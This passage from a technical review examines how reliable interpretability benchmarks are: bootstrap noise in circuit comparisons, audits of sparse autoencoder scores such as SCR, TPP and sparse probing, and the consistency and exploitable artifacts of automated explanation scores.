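Each interval is the middle 95% of A's leads across 10,000 bootstrap samples of the template's prompts. Neither interval includes 0, so this is a reversal between the two circuits. Resampling the prompts separately for A and B would give −0.04 to 0.14 for the first template, which includes 0. Using the same resampled prompts for both circuits gives a narrower interval because many prompts are easy or hard for both. A noise floor based on independent samples, like the one in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery*, is therefore often too strict for comparing two methods on the same prompts.

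The intervals apply to these two circuits and not yet to the methods that found them. Suppose that repeating both searches with new prompts and seeds makes the lead vary with a standard deviation of 0.04. The standard error for $R$ runs and $n$ test prompts is then roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.04^2}{R} + \frac{0.0875}{n}}$$

where 0.0875 is the variance of the difference between A's and B's results on one prompt from the first template. With one run and 200 prompts, the interval around a lead of 0.05 widens to −0.04 to 0.14. With ten runs and the same average lead, it is about 0.00 to 0.10, just above 0. To detect a real lead of 0.05 about 80% of the time would take about ten runs and 600 test prompts. A lead of 0.02 would take about 64 runs and 3,500 prompts. These numbers depend on the assumed variation, so researchers should estimate it from a few pilot runs first.

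A general claim that one method is better needs at least six independent tasks, however many prompts and seeds each task uses. If two methods were equally good, one or the other would win all of five tasks 6% of the time and all of six tasks 3% of the time. By the usual 5% standard, a method must therefore win all six of six tasks, or at least 12 of 14. Versions of one task don't count as independent tasks. EAP-IG beat EAP 21 times on IOI but lost to it on sequence completion in Llama-3.1. A claim about one task in one model needs no other tasks, but it still needs several templates and repeated searches.

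## Audits of sparse autoencoder benchmarks

Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) once and score it on many tests, whereas they run a new circuit search for each task. Rank reversals are easier to study with SAEs because the SAEs stay fixed while the score changes.

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) computes latents $z_j$ from an activation $x$, and the decoder reconstructs the activation as $\hat x = \sum_j z_j d_j + b$, with one direction $d_j per latent and a bias $b$. The directions form the SAE's dictionary, and the average number of nonzero latents per activation is its L0. Training minimizes the reconstruction error while limiting L0, which doesn't guarantee that the latents match concepts. Nobody has a complete list of a language model's concepts, so researchers rely on indirect scores.

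### What a high score should mean

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, collected eight scores into what became the standard suite. Four of them matter most here:

- Reconstruction compares $\hat x$ with $x$. One version, explained variance, is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average activation. A high value means that little information is lost, but the latents may still not match concepts.
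- Sparse probing picks the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between texts with and without a concept, and trains a probe on those alone. High accuracy at $k=1$ should mean that a single latent tracks the concept.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a probe trained on biased data, in which every professor is a man and every nurse a woman. The test sets the $N$ latents most associated with gender to zero and measures accuracy on balanced data. The score is the share of the possible improvement. If accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.75, and a probe trained directly on profession gets 0.90, SCR is 0.5. A high score should mean that a few latents hold gender without also holding profession.
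- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one probe per class, such as one for each profession. The test zeroes the $N$ latents most relevant to one class, and the score is the accuracy that this class's probe loses minus the average loss for the other classes. If the dentist probe loses 0.20 and the others lose 0.03, TPP is 0.17. A high score should mean that different classes use different latents.

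### Matryoshka SAEs

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types on two language models. Most types differ in how they push latents to zero. TopK, for example, keeps the $k$ largest latents for each activation, while BatchTopK keeps the largest across a whole batch, so some activations get more latents than others.

A Matryoshka SAE is trained to reconstruct each activation several times, for instance from its first 2,048 latents, its first 8,192, and all 32,768. This pushes general concepts into the early latents. It also discourages absorption, a fault in which, for example, a latent for "starts with S" does not activate on some words that start with S because more specific latents activate instead.

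The ranking of autoencoder types depends on the score. On Gemma-2 (2 billion parameters) at an L0 below 100, BatchTopK reconstructed best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. But at an L0 of 40 to 200, Matryoshka did best on five of the eight scores: sparse probing, SCR, TPP, absorption and RAVEL, which tests whether one fact can be edited without changing others. Gated reconstructs better than P-annealing but does worse on absorption.

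Matryoshka's lead often disappears above an L0 of 200, and its lead on SCR doesn't appear in the smaller model, Pythia-160M. The ranking of autoencoder types on SCR and TPP is stable when the tests zero 5 to 50 latents, but not when they zero 500.

### Detecting a concept and steering with it

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simpler methods on two tasks, detection and steering. Detection means recognizing which texts contain a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and steering means making the model bring the concept into its answers. The comparison used 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma-2 models.

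Difference-in-means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. The resulting direction detects the concept through its dot product with an activation, and steers the model when added to activations. An SAE latent detects the concept with its encoder weights and steers with its decoder direction. Prompting detects the concept by having a language model rate its presence, and steers by instructing the model to include it. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, trains one direction for both detection and steering.

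A language model gives each steered answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so it is zero if any grade is zero.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
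| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, latent chosen with labeled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its written label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Prompting steers far better than difference-in-means at all four layers, but difference-in-means detects better at three of them. The reversal in the last row is clearer, because the linear probe detects better than the SAE at every layer and the SAE always steers better. Nine methods have both scores, and 14 of their 36 pairs switch order, so Kendall's tau between the two rankings is only 0.22.

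The last two rows use the same SAEs and differ only in how Wu and colleagues chose the latent. Choosing it with labeled texts raises the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 and leaves the steering score about the same. The SAEs therefore did poorly at detection mostly because the wrong latents were chosen, which Wu and colleagues partly blame on the written labels.

Better selection of latents may also help steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, report that SAEs steer nearly as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, when a supervised pipeline selects and labels the latents. LoRA averaged 0.615 in AxBench, so SAEs with latents selected this way could score well above difference-in-means.

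### Scoring one SAE five times

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audits six of the suite's scores, including a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of 5. (Chanin is also a co-author of SAEBench.)

The audit first scores the same SAE five times, changing only the random seed. If a score has standard deviation $s$ across reruns, the gap between two SAEs scored once each has standard deviation $s\sqrt{2}$. With $s$ estimated from five runs, the gap has to exceed 2.78 times that, or about $3.93s$, to be reliable at the 95% level.

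| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, $k=1$ | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, $k=1$ | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.04 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

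For TPP with ten latents, the smallest reliable gap is larger than the average score. By Chanin's formula, averaging five runs per SAE reduces the smallest reliable gap to about $1.5s$ (the paper's rounded figure of $1.0s$ is too low).

### Scoring SAEs as they train

A score that measures quality should generally rise during training. Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at intervals. Reconstruction and sparse probing improved for all four, but SCR and TPP got worse when computed with 500 latents. With ten latents, TPP improved, but SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs.

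This test assumes that training improves an SAE in every respect. Concepts could in principle become more entangled while reconstruction improves, and SCR and TPP should then fall. The decline is therefore a reason to doubt the scores, but it doesn't prove them wrong.

Chanin also measured how similarly the scores rank SAEs. Across these four very different SAEs, the mean Spearman correlation between pairs of scores was 0.44. Across four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in the number of prefixes used per training step, it was 0.08. Sparse probing at $k=1$ had a correlation of −0.4 with sparse probing at $k=10$.

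The −0.4 means little by itself, because nine of the 24 possible orders of four SAEs correlate at −0.4 or lower with any given order. The 0.08 also seems to come largely from noise. Chanin trained each Matryoshka variant with three seeds and measured how much of each score's variance came from the variant, the seed and the point in training. The variant accounted for more than 20% of the variance, a share that noise alone would almost never produce, in only seven of 34 scores: four reconstruction scores, two settings of the 113-dataset sparse probing, and RAVEL. Most of the other scores don't reliably distinguish these SAEs, so disagreements among them are poor evidence of rank reversals.

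One disagreement between scores persisted after retraining. The variant with one prefix had the better reconstruction error on all three seeds, while the variant with two always did better on the 113-dataset sparse probing at $k=5$. A score that ranked the variants at random would be this consistent one time in 16, so about two of 34 scores would be this consistent by chance.

### Scoring SAEs against known features

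A score can have low noise and a rising trend without measuring the right thing. Chanin tested for this using artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026). These combine 16,384 known feature directions in 768 dimensions, with about 34 features active at a time. Many features form trees, so that a feature like "dog" can be active only when "animal" is, and some features are much more common than others.

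Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five types on these activations, each with 4,096 latents, and built artificial versions of the sparse probing, SCR and TPP tests. True recovery is the average cosine similarity between the SAE's directions and the known ones, after pairing them one to one. The table gives each score's Spearman correlation with true recovery.

| Score | Few latents | More | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
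| Sparse probing of single features ($k$ = 1, 4, 16) | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| SCR ($N$ = 10, 100, 500) | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP ($N$ = 10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| TPP on features too rare for the SAE to learn | +0.42 | +0.75 | +0.71 |

When 500 latents are zeroed, SCR tends to rank better dictionaries lower. Even with ten zeroed, it ranked a perfect oracle, built from 4,096 of the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. This may be because the oracle uses only one or two latents for the spurious feature, so zeroing ten also removes latents that the probe needs. TPP correlates better on features that the SAE shouldn't contain than on features it should contain, so it may partly measure how features mix.

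The case against SCR is weaker at ten latents, where its correlation of +0.65 is similar to sparse probing's. Chanin adds that this correlation ranged from +0.90 to −0.10 across variants of the synthetic data. But each variant had only five trained SAEs and one seed, so swings this large could occur by chance.

Even when the features are known, there is no single correct ranking. A second measure, F1, scores how closely each latent's activity matches the presence of its feature. F1 usually falls as L0 increases, while recovery of the feature directions stays level or rises slightly, so the best L0 depends on the measure used.

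Sparse probing does best in the audit, but it doesn't detect errors in the decoder. Chanin took an SAE trained on Gemma-2 and shuffled its decoder directions, so that each latent wrote the wrong direction. Sparse probing stayed at 0.86 because it uses only the encoder. The score for written explanations also stayed the same, at 0.79. SCR fell from 0.208 to −0.002 and RAVEL from 0.697 to 0.290. TPP fell from 0.046 to 0.004, although its standard deviation of 0.029 makes that drop less certain. If SCR and TPP are excluded, RAVEL is the only one of the six audited scores left that depends on the decoder.

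### Claims that depend on SCR and TPP

Chanin advises against using SCR or TPP at all. This most affects SAEBench's claim that Matryoshka SAEs are much better at separating concepts. Without those two scores, Matryoshka SAEs lead on three of six scores instead of five of eight. Of those three, RAVEL has little noise, and the audit didn't cover absorption. The third, sparse probing, is weaker support because it needs a gap of 0.035 at $k=1$ to tell SAEs apart, and Karvonen and colleagues found that all the SAE types scored within a narrow range.

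The paper's claim that only Matryoshka SAEs separate concepts better as the number of latents grows is more doubtful, because it depends mainly on SCR. Absorption got slightly worse in larger Matryoshka SAEs, though it worsened more in other types. The paper's appendix also reports that ReLU SAEs improved on SCR as they grew.

These results don't show that SAEBench's ranking is wrong. Its main SCR results come from zeroing 20 latents, a setting at which SCR still correlated positively with true recovery. With ten latents, though, SCR fell during training for BatchTopK SAEs but not for Matryoshka SAEs, so Matryoshka's lead may depend partly on how long the SAEs were trained.

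Results from outside SAEBench also support this. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's own tests on synthetic data, Matryoshka SAEs had the best true recovery and F1 despite poor reconstruction. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, reconstructed well but recovered features poorly. However, the synthetic data contains exactly the kind of hierarchy that Matryoshka SAEs suit.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, got the opposite result on SynthSAEBench data, with Matryoshka last of four types.

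| Type (20 active latents) | Explained variance | Similarity to true features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

Korznikov and colleagues take the low similarities as evidence that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee recovery. The values support this, but the ranking is the same in both columns. The conflict with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso may come from the measure, since Korznikov and colleagues use the closest match instead of one-to-one pairs. They also reused the training settings from their own toy experiment.

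### SAEs with random parts

In their main test, Korznikov and colleagues check whether SAEs score well even when some of their parts are frozen or constrained during training. A frozen decoder keeps its random directions while the encoder trains, and a frozen encoder keeps its random weights while the decoder trains. In a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2, averaged over three seeds. Causal editing is the RAVEL score.

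| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing, $k=1$ | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The paper concludes that the baselines match trained SAEs, and that current scores are therefore not enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features. It presents this as a criticism of the scores, not of SAEs. But the matches come from different baselines. The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on probing, against 0.72 for the trained SAE, and the soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on editing, against 0.72. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every score.

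Across three model layers and two SAE types, the trained SAEs were tested against every baseline. They were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With three seeds, the remaining comparisons don't establish that the trained SAEs and the baselines perform equally well.

The soft-frozen decoder is also not fully random. Since $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$, a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random starting point can still reach about 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point. The best of the SAE's 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the allowed range has practically no chance of containing a given feature, but a direction in that range can still be a useful partial match.

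The fully frozen decoder baseline scores higher than the fully frozen encoder baseline on probing but lower on editing, and both gaps are large compared with the variation across seeds. This makes sense, because probing uses only the encoder, while editing also needs the decoder to write the right directions. The frozen decoder's good probing score is therefore weak evidence that sparse probing gives high scores to random features. The frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline for probing, and it scores lower.

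The editing score also has a high floor. It averages two rates, how often the edit works and how often other facts stay unchanged, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. On Llama-3 8B, one failed baseline had an explained variance of 0 and performed at chance on probing, yet scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE.

Completely random SAEs do clearly worse than trained ones on most tests. In Chanin's audit, an SAE with random weights and a matched L0 scored 0.744 on sparse probing, against 0.858 for the trained SAE, and 0.291 on RAVEL, against 0.697. But 0.744 is far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so a fairly high probing score alone is weak evidence that training worked.

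Karvonen and colleagues randomized the language model instead of the SAE. SAEs trained on the random model did much worse on sparse probing and SCR, but better on TPP. They caution that TPP isn't comparable across models, because probes on the random model start from lower accuracy. They also found that SAE latents did significantly better than MLP neurons on the score for written explanations.

### From synthetic data to language models

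Success on synthetic data may not carry over to a language model. In Korznikov and colleagues' toy experiment, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, four types of SAE all had an explained variance of about 0.71, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%. On Gemma-2, however, frozen baselines came as close to the trained SAE for TopK as they did for the other types. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's earlier advantage to the toy setup.

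Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test. Its activations are sums of fixed directions, as SAEs assume, so a type of SAE that fails there is unlikely to work on a language model. A type that passes could still fail if the language model represents some concepts in another way. The results also depend on details such as how often features are active. When Chanin made features 1.5 times as frequent, sparse probing's correlation with true recovery rose from +0.23 to +0.73 on features that the SAE wasn't supposed to contain. Nobody knows which frequencies are realistic for a language model.

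Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that SynthSAEBench is realistic because it reproduces known results from language models, including Matryoshka's success on SAEBench. This argument is also partly circular. Matryoshka's success rests partly on SCR and TPP, which Chanin then rejects, in part because of how they behave on SynthSAEBench. The evidence from reseeding and training avoids this problem because it comes from real language models, but it can't show which SAE has found the right features. RAVEL and the scores for written explanations have no test against known features, because they need real text and a real model.

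## Studies that compare scores for automated explanations

An SAE can have millions of latents, too many for people to interpret by hand. Researchers have one language model, the explainer, describe each latent from passages that activate it, and another, the scorer, test the description. They then compare SAEs by their average scores over many latents. Researchers use several such tests, and a description that does well on one can do badly on another.

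### Four ways to score one description

Suppose a latent activates on the names of vessels, and the explainer describes it as "words about boats". Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, explain four ways to score this description:

- **Simulation.** The scorer reads the description and a passage, such as "The old ferry left the harbor at dawn", and predicts the activation at each token. Say it predicts 9 for "ferry", 6 for "harbor" and 0 elsewhere, when the real values are 8 for "ferry" and 0 elsewhere. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, here 0.81.
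- **Detection.** The scorer reads several unmarked passages and picks those that fit the description. If it picks 90% of the passages that activate the latent and 20% of those that don't, it is right 90% and 80% of the time, for a balanced accuracy of 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5.
- **Fuzzing.** Each passage now has some tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the marked tokens fit the description. It should accept a marked "ferry" and reject a marked "dawn". The score is again an accuracy.
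- **Intervention scoring.** The researchers raise the latent artificially while the model writes. "On Saturday we" might continue with "sailed to the island" instead of "went to the cinema". The scorer estimates how probable the description is after each text. If that is 2% after the steered text and 0.1% after the ordinary one, the score is log 20, or 3.0. The final score is an average over many prompts.

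A strong enough intervention can make the model repeat a single word, which is trivial to describe. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions of equal strength, measured by the KL divergence between the model's normal and steered outputs.

### How far the scores agree

Paulo and colleagues used five scores to rate each of 800 descriptions of latents in Gemma-2 (9 billion parameters). Two of the scores, embedding and surprisal, are alternatives to the tests above that need less compute. The embedding score measures how much more similar the description is to activating passages than to other passages. Surprisal measures whether the description makes activating passages easier for a language model to predict. The table gives the Spearman correlations between the scores.

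| | Fuzzing | Detection | Simulation | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.73 | | | |
| Simulation | 0.75 | 0.44 | | |
| Embedding | 0.41 | 0.71 | 0.28 | |
| Surprisal | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.79 |

If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.75 means that two tests order about 22% of pairs of descriptions differently. For detection and simulation, which have a correlation of 0.44, the share is about 35%.

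Fuzzing and simulation agree fairly well because most SAE activations are zero, so predicting activations is mostly a matter of finding the active tokens. Detection only asks whether the passage as a whole activates the latent. The paper gives examples of latents on which two tests disagree:

| Description (shortened) | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Verbs that link a subject to additional information | Fuzzing, 0.90 | Detection, 0.43 |
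| URLs containing query parameters | Fuzzing, 0.97 | Simulation, 0.19 |
| Logical operators and conjunctions | Simulation, 0.73 | Embedding, 0.43 |
| Words that connect clauses or indicate movement | Embedding, 0.74 | Simulation, 0.04 |

The first description names the right kind of token but not the contexts in which the latent activates. The scorer recognizes a linking verb when "is needed" is marked, but without marks it can't identify which of the many passages with such verbs activate the latent.

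The URL description has a different flaw in that it doesn't specify which part of the URL activates the latent. A fuzzing scorer can accept any marked part of a URL, but a simulator has to predict which part activates the latent.

In the third case, the problem is more with the test than with the description. The simulator correctly picked out "plus" in a sentence about installation costs, but the embedding score was low because that sentence has little in common with a description of logical operators. The last description fits the general topic of the passages, which mention motion, but the simulator picked the wrong words.

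Paulo and colleagues also asked people to rate 81 descriptions against passages. Fuzzing correlated best with the ratings (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59), while surprisal and embedding had much lower correlations (0.34 and 0.32). The top rating was for descriptions that explain which tokens are active, so the scale may have favored fuzzing and simulation over detection.

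### Descriptions that predict inputs but not effects

A latent could activate on the names of boats but make the model write about insurance when its activation is increased. The explanation "words about boats" would then score well on simulation, detection and fuzzing but fail the intervention test. Paulo and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues showing that the usual scores are a poor guide to how well a description predicts the effect of intervening on a neuron.

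A latent can also have a low detection score even though its effect on the model's output is easy to describe. Paulo and colleagues found a latent with a detection score of 0.6 that makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but has no simple description in terms of its inputs. They suggest that many latents with low scores are like this, and report a slight negative correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores in one late layer.

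That correlation, however, is between scores for two different descriptions of each latent. The fuzzing scores were for descriptions written from activating passages, and the intervention scores were for new descriptions written from the tokens that steering made more likely. The result shows that some latents' effects are clearer than their triggers, but it can't show how often a description of a latent's inputs fails to predict its effects.

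FADE, a set of four scores that Puri and colleagues introduced in 2025, includes a test that can. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, used all four along with detection and fuzzing:

- Clarity has a language model write passages from the description and checks whether they activate the latent.
- Responsiveness checks whether real activating passages fit the description better than random ones do.
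- Purity sorts passages by activation and checks whether those at the top fit the description.
- Faithfulness checks whether the model's continuations fit the description better when the latent is raised than when it is ablated.

Boggust and colleagues compared three ways of writing descriptions, including their own, which uses a small formal language instead of ordinary English. Their method beat an older one on clarity for all three SAEs they tested, and also on detection, fuzzing and responsiveness for two of them. Its scores were mostly close to those of the stronger English-language method. They found no clear reversal in how the methods ranked from one score to another.

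### Descriptions that are too broad or too narrow

Some scores hardly change when a description is plainly wrong. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) proposes two tests for this. Each test alters the correct labels, which mark whether each input contains the concept, and a sound score should drop as a result. The missing-labels test removes a random half of the positive labels, as if the description were too narrow. The extra-labels test adds random positive labels until there are twice as many, as if the description were too broad.

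Suppose the boat latent activates on 100 of 100,000 passages. These are the scores for a description that fits exactly those 100, one that fits only 50 of them, and one that fits all 100 plus 100 others:

| Score | Correct | Too narrow | Too broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of active passages that fit the description | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Share of fitting passages that are active | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Balanced accuracy | 1 | 0.75 | 0.9995 |
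| F-measure | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Balanced accuracy hardly drops for the broad description, because the 100 passages it wrongly includes are only 0.1% of the inactive ones. By this score, the broad description would rank well above the narrow one, although the two have equal F-measures and correlations.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores on real neurons and probes from vision and language models, and on idealized neurons. To pass, a score had to drop by more than 0.001 for over 90% of the units in every version of the tests. Only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, the F-measure, Jaccard's coefficient and the area under the precision-recall curve. Balanced accuracy and AUROC failed the extra-labels test because they dropped for only 54% and 59% of the real units, respectively.

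Correlation, the formula behind simulation scores, passed only when the inputs were a random sample. Researchers usually mix top-activating passages with random ones to save money. With half the inputs from each group, correlation dropped for only 60% of units in the extra-labels test, because 25 random inputs seldom include one that a slightly too broad description wrongly covers.

The choice of passages therefore matters as much as the formula. Even the F-measure wouldn't reveal that the boat description is too broad if the test used 100 active and 100 random inactive passages, since on average only 0.1 of the inactive ones would fit the description. Detection has the same weakness. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random inactive passages can't show whether a latent activates on a word everywhere or only in certain contexts, and they suggest drawing harder examples from similar latents.

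Oikarinen and colleagues also measured how well each score separates right from wrong descriptions for units whose function is known, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. On a scale where 1 is perfect and chance is near 0, correlation scored 0.88 on the full data and 0.66 on the mixed sample, though part of that drop may come from using only 50 inputs. The F-measure, which passed both tests, scored 0.81, and balanced accuracy, which failed one, scored 0.80. Failing a test is a good reason to distrust a score for rare latents, but the score can still be useful elsewhere.

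### Scoring the same latents again

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether a latent keeps its score when only the procedure changes. They used about 250 latents per experiment from SAEs on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, a Swiss language model. One experiment compared four text collections and another compared five random draws of activating passages. Others compared two explainers, and an original description with three paraphrases.

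The table gives the reliability of each score, which is the share of its variance that comes from stable differences between latents. The first number is for Pythia and the second for Apertus. Values near 0 mean that a latent's score under one condition barely predicts its score under another. Estimates can fall slightly below 0.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
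| Text collection | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 | 0.12, 0.11 |
| Draw of passages | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 | −0.01, −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 | 0.48, 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 | 0.65, 0.85 |

A latent may behave differently in computer code and in encyclopedia articles, so low reliability across text collections isn't necessarily a fault. Scores should vary much less between samples from the same collection. Yet for one latent, five samples produced nearly identical descriptions of algebraic equations, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The ten latents with the highest simulation scores on one sample overlapped with the top ten on another no more than chance would predict.

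The average simulation score also varied across the five draws in much the same way on both models. It was 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12 on Pythia, and 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13 on Apertus. Independent random draws wouldn't produce the same pattern in two unrelated models. Perhaps each draw took the same positions from every latent's list of top passages. Judging by the published averages and standard deviations, removing this shared shift would raise simulation's reliability on Pythia only to about 0.12, so the result still holds.

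It may not hold for simulation in general, though. With the prompt printed in the paper, the scorer gives one number per passage instead of one per token, and all the passages in a draw come from the latent's top 100. Predicting which of ten strongly activating passages activates the latent most is much harder than finding the active tokens.

The paper's conclusion that fuzzing is unreliable under every condition also needs qualifying. Its fuzzing scores averaged about 0.55 on Pythia and 0.52 on Apertus, barely above chance, whereas Paulo and colleagues report a median of 0.76 on Gemma-2. When nearly every latent scores close to 0.5, few stable differences between latents can be detected, so reliability is bound to be low. Van der Ben and colleagues show that their version of fuzzing works poorly, but a version that works better might also be more reliable.

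### Do the scores rank SAE types?

Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three types of SAE: BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Standard (an ordinary ReLU SAE). They estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the type and how much from the four procedural choices. On Pythia, the type accounted for at most 2% of the variation in any score. On Apertus, it reached 15% for detection, where the text collection accounted for 46%.

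These shares describe scores of single latents. A comparison of SAEs averages over hundreds of latents, which cancels much of the random variation, so it can still be informative when the SAE type accounts for only a small share. Averaging doesn't cancel shifts that affect all latents at once, and such shifts occurred between the five draws. The average simulation score moved by 0.65 between draws on Pythia, while the largest gap between SAE types was 0.15.

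That largest gap was between Matryoshka and Standard. Matryoshka scored 0.44 standard deviations lower on simulation, but the two were practically tied on fuzzing, with a difference of 0.01. Matryoshka was slightly ahead on detection (0.678 to 0.658), but chance could explain a lead that small. Whether the types appear to differ therefore depends on the score, but these results aren't convincing evidence of a rank reversal.

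The Apertus results seem to contain a clear one:

| SAE on Apertus | Simulation | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.508 | 0.700 |
| Matryoshka | 0.675 | 0.619 |
| Standard | 0.637 | 0.618 |
| BatchTopK, in the explainer experiment | 0.672 | 0.617 |

BatchTopK ranks last on simulation and first on detection. Its detection gap with Matryoshka is about 0.7 standard deviations, though the paper calls all the differences on Apertus small. In the experiment on explainers (last row), BatchTopK had almost exactly the same scores as Matryoshka has here, so the reversal probably comes from the latents or passages used in each experiment rather than the type of SAE. This supports the paper's main argument better than the variance shares do.

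### High scores without reading the description

A score can be perfectly repeatable and still not depend on the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for simple rules that pass the tests using neither the description nor the text. The data came mainly from Neuronpedia, a public website that stores descriptions of latents and their scores.

In the site's fuzzing data for GPT-2 small, passages that activate the latent have 1.9 marked tokens on average, while inactive passages have 3.6. This is because the code marks only fairly strong activations in the activating passages, but sets the number of marks in the inactive ones by counting all active tokens, including weak ones. A rule that only counts marks, given the number in the inactive passages, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the scoring.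 A similar rule that wasn't given this number still reached 0.902 on 500 new latents, compared with 0.844 for the models.

In simulation data, the position of a token or passage can also help predict activations without an explanation. The stored passages are 17 tokens long, and the middle token has the strongest activation in 91% of those that activate. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 elsewhere gives an average correlation of 0.73. In a set that OpenAI released for GPT-2 XL, the five top-activating passages come first in each file. Predicting 1 for every token in those five passages and 0 for all other tokens scores 0.227, while GPT-4's simulations from real descriptions scored 0.160.

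These rules show what a scorer could exploit, but not whether scorers do so. GPT-4 never saw the order of the files. When Chen rebuilt the fuzzing data so that the marks gave no clues to the answer, the score from Llama-3.1 (70 billion parameters) changed by only 0.001. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed some sign of relying on position. It accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked, although those passages may also have been harder to judge.

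Chen then tested simulation on ordinary web text, cut so that the strongest activation could fall anywhere. The scorer was Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers. The average score fell from 0.478 on the stored passages to 0.331 on the new ones, and scores fell for 44 of 49 latents. They seem to have fallen mainly because the new passages were 64 tokens long instead of 17. In a separate comparison, length changed the score by 0.084, while centering the passages changed it by less than 0.01. With descriptions shuffled between latents, the score on the new text was only 0.013, so Jev was using the descriptions.

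The two sets ranked the 49 latents fairly similarly, with a Spearman correlation of 0.73. The study found no evidence that the clues change the ranking, but the test was weak: when Chen planted a position clue for half the latents, it failed to detect the clue in all 200 trials. It is safer to conclude that we can learn little about a description from the level of its score on such data, and that whether the clues affect rankings remains open.

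### Random transformers

A score can also accurately rate a description without measuring what the model has learned. Chen cites a 2026 paper by Heap and colleagues, which found that SAEs trained on randomly initialized transformers get explanation scores close to those of SAEs for trained transformers.

These scores may still be correct. A random transformer turns different words into different activations, so an SAE can find a latent that activates on "boat", and "the word 'boat'" is then a correct description. On a trained model, the scores do distinguish trained SAEs from random ones, with Paulo and colleagues reporting a median fuzzing score of 0.76 for a trained SAE and 0.55 for a randomly initialized one. A high score is therefore evidence that a latent has a describable trigger, but not that the latent results from training the language model.

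### Different virtues or poor instruments

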